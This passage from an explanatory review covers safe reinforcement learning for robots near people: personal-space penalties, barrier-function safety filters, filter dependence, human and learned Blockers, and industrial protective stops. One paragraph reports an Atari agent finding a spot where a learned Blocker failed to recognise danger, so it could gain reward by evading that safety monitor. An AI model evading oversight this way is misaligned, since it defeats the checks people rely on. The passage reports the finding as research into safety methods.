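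They also tried their robot with real people. In 18 trials, it drove through a 5-by-5-metre space with one to four people, who walked slowly because the robot's top speed was only 0.5 metres per second. It succeeded 15 times and hit a wall in the other three trials, having trained in a simulator without walls. It hit nobody, but with so few trials, the true rate of collisions with people could be as high as about 15%.

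The other studies provide less evidence from real robots. Chen and colleagues show a video of their policy running on a Segway robot but report no success or collision rates for those runs. The Frozone team tested two robots in indoor crowds and noted that people generally helped to avoid collisions, which made the task easier than in simulation. Kästner and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues, and Soualhi and colleagues tested their rewards only in simulation.

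These studies infer comfort from distances and times, and none of the crowd-navigation experiments with personal-space penalties described here asked people to rate their comfort. Soualhi and colleagues plan a study of human preferences. Hall's zones describe the space that people keep from one another, but people may want more or less room around a robot, depending on its size, speed and noise. The choice of boundary can determine whether a robot appears considerate. For example, a robot that passes 1 metre from an older person incurs no penalty under Chen and colleagues' reward, but it is half a metre inside the fixed zone that Kästner and colleagues drew.

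## Blocking unsafe actions instead of penalising them

Penalties influence which actions a policy learns to propose, but they have no effect once the robot is moving. A safety filter checks each proposed action during movement and replaces any that would lead to a violation, regardless of its expected reward. Frozone already worked roughly this way, turning a robot in a crowd away from pedestrians without changing the reward.

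A penalty needs only a detector that registers a violation after it happens, whereas a filter needs a model or rule that predicts the violation and a safe action to replace the unsafe one. Some filters choose the safe action closest to the one the agent proposed, while others switch to a simple backup controller, which might just brake. The filter also has to predict far enough ahead. Dalal and colleagues' safety layer considers only the next time step, so it can let a moving robot reach a state where it can no longer stop in time.

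### A control barrier function near a person

A control barrier function is a formula h that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. For an obstacle, Guerrier, Soma and colleagues (2025), in *Guided by Guardrails*, start from the squared distance to its centre minus the square of the safe distance δ. If p is the vector from the person to the robot, then

$$h=\lVert p\rVert^2-\delta^2 .$$

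The safe set is all positions where h is at least zero. When δ is 1 metre, that means everything outside a circle of radius 1 metre around the person.

The filter then limits how fast h may fall. Suppose the person stands still and the action is the robot's velocity u. The rate of change of h is 2p·u, and the condition on the next action is

$$2\,p\cdot u\;\ge\;-\alpha h ,$$

where the designer chooses α, a positive number. Far from the person, h is large and the robot may approach quickly. At the edge of the zone h is zero, so the robot may move along the edge or away from it, but not inwards.

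If the proposed velocity k breaks the condition, the filter carries out the closest velocity that satisfies it:

$$u^{*}=k+\mu\,p,\qquad \mu=\max\left(0,\ \frac{-\alpha h-2\,p\cdot k}{2\lVert p\rVert^2}\right).$$

For example, a robot is 2 metres from the person, with α at 1 per second, and its proposed action is to approach at 1 metre per second while drifting sideways at 0.5. The value of h is 3, and the action would lower it by 4 per second when the limit is 3. The correction μ is 1/8, which reduces the approach speed to 0.75 metres per second and leaves the sideways speed unchanged.

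| Distance from the person | h | Fastest approach allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 8 | 1.33 m/s |
| 2 m | 3 | 0.75 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 1.25 | 0.42 m/s |
| 1.1 m | 0.21 | 0.10 m/s |
| 1 m | 0 | 0 |

The goal reward doesn't appear in these formulas, so raising it from 20 to 100 doesn't change what the filter allows. This is the filter's main advantage over a penalty. But the filter doesn't plan a way past the person. If the policy keeps outputting actions that drive the robot straight at them, then even without a penalty the robot slows down, stops in front of the zone and stays there.

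Wheeled robots complicate the mathematics because they cannot slide sideways. When the robot turns on the spot, its distance from the person does not change at first, so the condition above does not constrain steering. Guerrier and colleagues solved this by measuring the distance from a point slightly ahead of the robot's centre, which moves as soon as the robot turns. This lets their filter correct both speed and steering.

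### Training with the filter switched on

A designer can train a policy with penalties and add the filter after training, or leave the filter on throughout training. *Safety Filtering While Training* (Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig, 2024) compared the two approaches on a simulated drone that had to fly a figure of eight in 5 seconds. The position limits were 5% smaller than the figure, so following the figure exactly would have broken them.

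Their filter used a model of the drone to look 20 steps (0.4 seconds) ahead. It accepted an action only if the drone could then reach a set of states where a backup controller would keep it safe. During training, it corrected the drone's actions and ruled out unsafe starting positions. Each correction also reduced the reward by a penalty proportional to the correction's squared size. The comparison agents trained without the filter and received either a fixed penalty for each violation or no penalty. The researchers trained each version five times, and the highest possible return was 250.

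| Training | Training steps with a violation | Return with the filter on | Return with the filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 82.8% | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| No filter, penalty of 0.1 | 67.0% | 210.3 | 222.2 |
| No filter, penalty of 1 | 74.5% | 199.1 | 206.8 |
| Filter, correction weight 0.1 | 0.23% | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| Filter, correction weight 1 | 0.22% | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Filter, correction weight 10 | 0.22% | 210.7 | 210.7 |
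| Filter, correction weight 100 | 0.22% | 202.4 | 202.3 |

The filter nearly eliminated violations during training, and no penalty came close to that. It made much less difference to the finished drone. The best filtered version beat the best penalised one by about 4 points, with standard deviations of about 14. A designer who trains in simulation would have done nearly as well by training with a well-chosen penalty and adding a filter afterwards.

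Agents without the filter failed to learn when the penalty was above 1, and also when the first violation ended the episode. An untrained drone, like the four-legged robot with more than 60 limits, breaks some limit almost immediately. The filter avoids this problem by blocking the violation and letting the episode continue.

The filter made each training step take about five times as long, although filtered agents needed fewer steps. With the filter on from the start, the drone also learned to stop choosing actions that the filter had to correct. An agent trained without the filter may keep pushing against a limit while the filter repeatedly corrects it, causing jerky motion called chattering. Penalising violations also reduced chattering.

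The researchers then flew a real drone five times with each policy, keeping the filter on in every flight. The unpenalised policy averaged 264 out of a possible 375, the one with a violation penalty of 1 averaged 312, and the filtered one with a correction weight of 1 averaged 316.

### When different proposals become the same action

Filtering also hides information from the agent. At 2 metres from the person, the filter above reduces approach speeds of 0.8, 1 and 5 metres per second to 0.75. All three proposals lead to the same movement and reward, so the agent cannot learn that 5 is a worse proposal than 0.8. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing.

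Many algorithms improve a policy by finding which small change to an action would raise its estimated value. Past the filter's limit, the estimate does not change in the direction of the correction, so a policy that proposes 5 metres per second gets no signal to slow down. Markgraf and colleagues prove this for a perfect value estimate and note that the errors in a real one may help by giving it some slope.

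Penalising the size of the correction restores the signal. With a weight of 1 on the squared difference, the three proposals lose about 0.003, 0.06 and 18 points. A robot that proposes 0.75 to begin with makes exactly the same movement and loses nothing, so in theory any weight above zero is enough. A penalty for entering the zone, by contrast, must be large enough to outweigh the detour around it. In practice the weight still matters. With the filter off, the drone's policies were useless at weights of 0.1 and 1, but at 10 they flew just as well as with it on.

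Markgraf and colleagues compared two ways of building in the filter. The simpler one treats it as part of the environment, so the agent learns its effects from experience. The other makes it the last layer of the policy and calculates how changes to the proposed action alter the corrected action. The best achievable return is the same for both. For algorithms that choose actions at random and estimate only the value of states, such as A2C, they prove that the two methods produce identical updates.

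The two arrangements gave different results with TD3, which learns a single action for each state. Building the filter into the policy often made training fail, because the calculated effect of changing the action is exactly zero in the direction of the correction, however good the value estimate is. Extra terms that penalised the correction fixed this, and the improved version matched or beat the simpler arrangement but took 3 to 12 times as long to compute.

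The tests covered four simulated tasks, with seven training runs for each version. Correction penalties did not always help. On a pendulum with TD3 and the simpler arrangement, the average return fell from −11.5 without a penalty to −13.2, −29.3 and −23.3 at weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 1. The filter rarely intervened there, so the penalty had little to correct. In a navigation task with three obstacles, at least one of them between the robot and its goal, all the remedies slightly lowered the returns of A2C. The best route in that task runs along the edge of the safe region. An agent that varies its actions at random often crosses that edge, and a correction penalty probably teaches it to stay further away than necessary.

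### Whether agents come to depend on the filter

An agent that has always had a filter may never learn to stay safe without one. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) tested this with 880 agents in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, where "run time assurance" means a filter of this kind. The tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking a spacecraft under a speed limit that tightened as the craft got closer, much like the limit a designer would want near a person. After training, they tested every agent with the filter on and off.

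The next table shows docking results for PPO (one of the two algorithms tested) with a filter that handed control to a backup controller. Each row covers ten training runs.

| Docking task | Penalty for each intervention | Success with the filter on | Success with the filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
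| Three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

On the pendulum, PPO agents succeeded every time with or without the same kind of filter. Hamilton and colleagues found that agents sometimes become dependent on the filter, and that this varied between training runs of the same design. Penalising interventions made dependence less likely.

Agents can also depend on a filter in ways that success rates don't show. With another filter in the two-dimensional task, agents trained without an intervention penalty docked in 85% of runs with the filter on and 83% with it off, but with it off they broke a speed limit on about 155 of 230 steps. Agents that had been penalised for interventions broke one on about 1 step in 700, as did agents trained with no filter and a penalty for violations, though the latter docked less often. Agents learned to respect the limits when trained with either penalty, but not with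 the filter alone.

Guerrier and colleagues' later experiment shows why. A simulated robot drove at a fixed speed in an arena 1.5 metres wide and earned 10 points for reaching a goal. It lost 10 points if it hit the one obstacle, but the episode continued. The team trained four versions, ten times each, and tested them with and without the filter.

| Version | With the filter | Without the filter |
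|---|---|---|
| Penalty only | Did not learn to reach the goal | Still hit the obstacle |
| Filter throughout training | Reached the goal | Drove through the obstacle |
| Extra penalty for differing from the filter's action, without blocking | Did not learn to reach the goal | Behaved more or less at random |
| Filter phased out during training | Reached the goal | Reached the goal and avoided the obstacle |

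The filter had kept the second agent from ever losing 10 points, so the agent never learned to avoid the obstacle. It even assigned high values to positions inside the obstacle when the goal lay beyond. The same happened on a real four-wheeled robot. In the fourth version, the executed action was a weighted average of the actions proposed by the policy and the filter, and the filter's weight fell to zero by the end. That agent first learned to reach the goal and only later to avoid the obstacle, presumably once the filter was weak enough for the agent to lose some points. Phasing out a filter therefore brings back violations during training, so it should be done in a simulator.

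The penalty-only agent's failure fits what happened to Dalal and colleagues' spaceship. An exploring robot that can lose 10 points repeatedly may get little but losses from training. The failure occurred in one task with one obstacle, though. In Hamilton and colleagues' tasks, by contrast, agents trained with a plain penalty for violations were consistently among the best when tested without a filter.

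A policy's dependence on the filter does no harm as long as the filter stays on and works. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues advise against ever removing the filter, because all their policies broke limits without it, even those with heavy correction penalties. A policy that avoids people without the filter's help is still worth having, because it is the only protection left when the filter's model is wrong.

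### A person who blocks the action

When nobody can write a rule for which actions are unsafe, a person can block them instead. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested this on three Atari games in *Trial without Error*. For about four hours, one of the researchers watched a slowed-down game and replaced every action about to cause a "catastrophe" with a safe one. The catastrophe was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen in Pong, shooting one's own barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on the first level in Road Runner. The agent also received a penalty for each blocked action.

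A neural network called the Blocker then learned to imitate the human's decisions and took over for the rest of training. The researchers compared agents trained this way with agents that received the penalty but could still carry out the unsafe action. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the highest return the agent could earn in an episode, so the agent could never gain from causing a catastrophe.

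Agents with the Blocker caused no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders, while agents with only a penalty never stopped causing them. In Pong, the researchers traced this to forgetting, the problem that Lipton and colleagues had described. While learning continued, the blocked agent still attempted a catastrophe about once in 80 episodes. When the researchers stopped the learning and made the agent always take its most likely action, the attempts stopped. Making it do so while it was still learning did not help.

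The Blocker worked less well in Road Runner, where the agent could earn more by dying at the right moment and replaying the easy first level, and so had an incentive to get past the Blocker. After 16 million frames, it learned to wait for its pursuer in the top right corner of the screen, where the Blocker did not recognise the danger. Twenty minutes spent correcting the training labels cut the death rate by a factor of 20, to 0.0001 per frame. A learned filter misses some unsafe actions, and an agent that gains reward from those actions will tend to find them.

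The larger obstacle was human time. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as

$$C=t\times\rho\times N ,$$

where t is the time a person needs per observation, N is the number of catastrophes the Blocker needs as examples, and ρ is the number of observations for each catastrophe. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which gives a little over four hours. An agent that had already learned to avoid the forbidden area would attempt it only about once in 100,000 observations, and the same 120 examples would take 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms to explore, they estimate at least a year. The method gets more expensive as the agent gets safer, which is bad news for robots near people, where near-collisions ought to be rare from the start.

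People still supervise robots in this way. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes two methods, RLIF, which gives a negative reward when a human takes over, and HIL-SERL, which stores the person's corrections as training data. Such systems generally need an operator to watch and decide when to step in. *UniIntervene++* gives that job to a second learning agent, which also chooses the correction and hands back control, with the human as a last resort.

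### Where the guarantee runs out

A filter's guarantee depends on how accurate its model is. The barrier function above assumes that the robot can change its velocity instantly, but the robot from the corridor drives at 1 metre per second and needs 1 metre to stop. With α at 1, the filter starts slowing the robot 1.4 metres from the zone, which is enough. With α at 4, the filter first intervenes 28 centimetres from the zone, and the robot enters the zone even though every command it received satisfied the condition.

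Designers can allow for some error in the model, but they have to decide how much. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' filter is guaranteed to be safe if the real drone never departs from the model by more than a set bound. The largest error they measured was 0.127, but because there were many outliers, they set the bound at 0.052, the average plus three standard deviations. The guarantee therefore did not cover some of the errors they had measured.

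People are harder to model than drones. When the person moves, the rate at which h changes depends on the difference between the person's velocity and the robot's. At 2 metres, with the person walking towards the robot at 1 metre per second, the condition requires the robot to back away at 0.25 metres per second. A filter designed for a stationary person would let the robot approach at 0.75 metres per second, and the person would be inside the 1-metre zone after about 0.7 seconds. Guerrier and colleagues used a stationary obstacle and tracked the real robot's position with a motion-capture system.

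The designer could assume the worst, for example that anyone may walk straight at the robot at 1.6 metres per second. The robot would then have to retreat from everyone within 3.5 metres, so it could not work in a crowd. An overly cautious assumption makes the robot freeze just as too large a penalty does, but the designer can see the assumption and argue about it.

Sometimes no action is safe. Suppose two people approach from opposite sides at 0.5 metres per second and each is 1.2 metres away. To satisfy the condition for one person, the robot must move away at about 0.3 metres per second, which takes it towards the other. No action satisfies both conditions, but the software still has to output one. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues let their filter exceed the limits, with a penalty, when it could not satisfy them, which is why 0.22% of training steps still had violations. Hamilton and colleagues'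 filters try to keep the system in states from which a safe action remains, which the earlier theory calls viable states. That works for a spacecraft, but a robot can be forced out of those states because it cannot stop two people from walking up to it.

### Protective stops and terminated episodes

Industrial robots already have a last line of defence that sounds like a terminating penalty, called a protective stop. The current international safety standard for these robots, ISO 10218:2025, uses the term for an interruption that halts the robot to protect people and keeps its place in the program so that it can resume. Unlike an emergency stop, which a person triggers, a protective stop can be automatic, for instance when a sensor detects someone too close.

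A protective stop, unlike the end of a training episode, has to bring a moving machine to rest while the person is still there and perhaps still walking. A robot moving at 1 metre per second that reacts within 0.1 seconds and brakes at 2 metres per second squared travels 0.35 metres before it stops. In that time, a person walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers almost another metre. The sensor must therefore trigger the stop while the two are still about 1.3 metres apart. The robot in the corridor has weaker brakes and needs about 4.5 metres.

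A protective stop also does not depend on what the policy has learned, and the standard sets reliability requirements for the parts of the control system that carry it out.

A protective stop can still change what a robot learns. In the room with two routes, suppose the stop halts the robot just before the zone and the person moves aside three steps later. The direct route then takes 9 steps and earns 11 points, one more than the detour. A robot trained with a realistic simulation of the stop would learn to drive up to people and wait for them to move. If the stop ended the training episode instead, the robot would learn to take the detour and would rarely trigger the stop.
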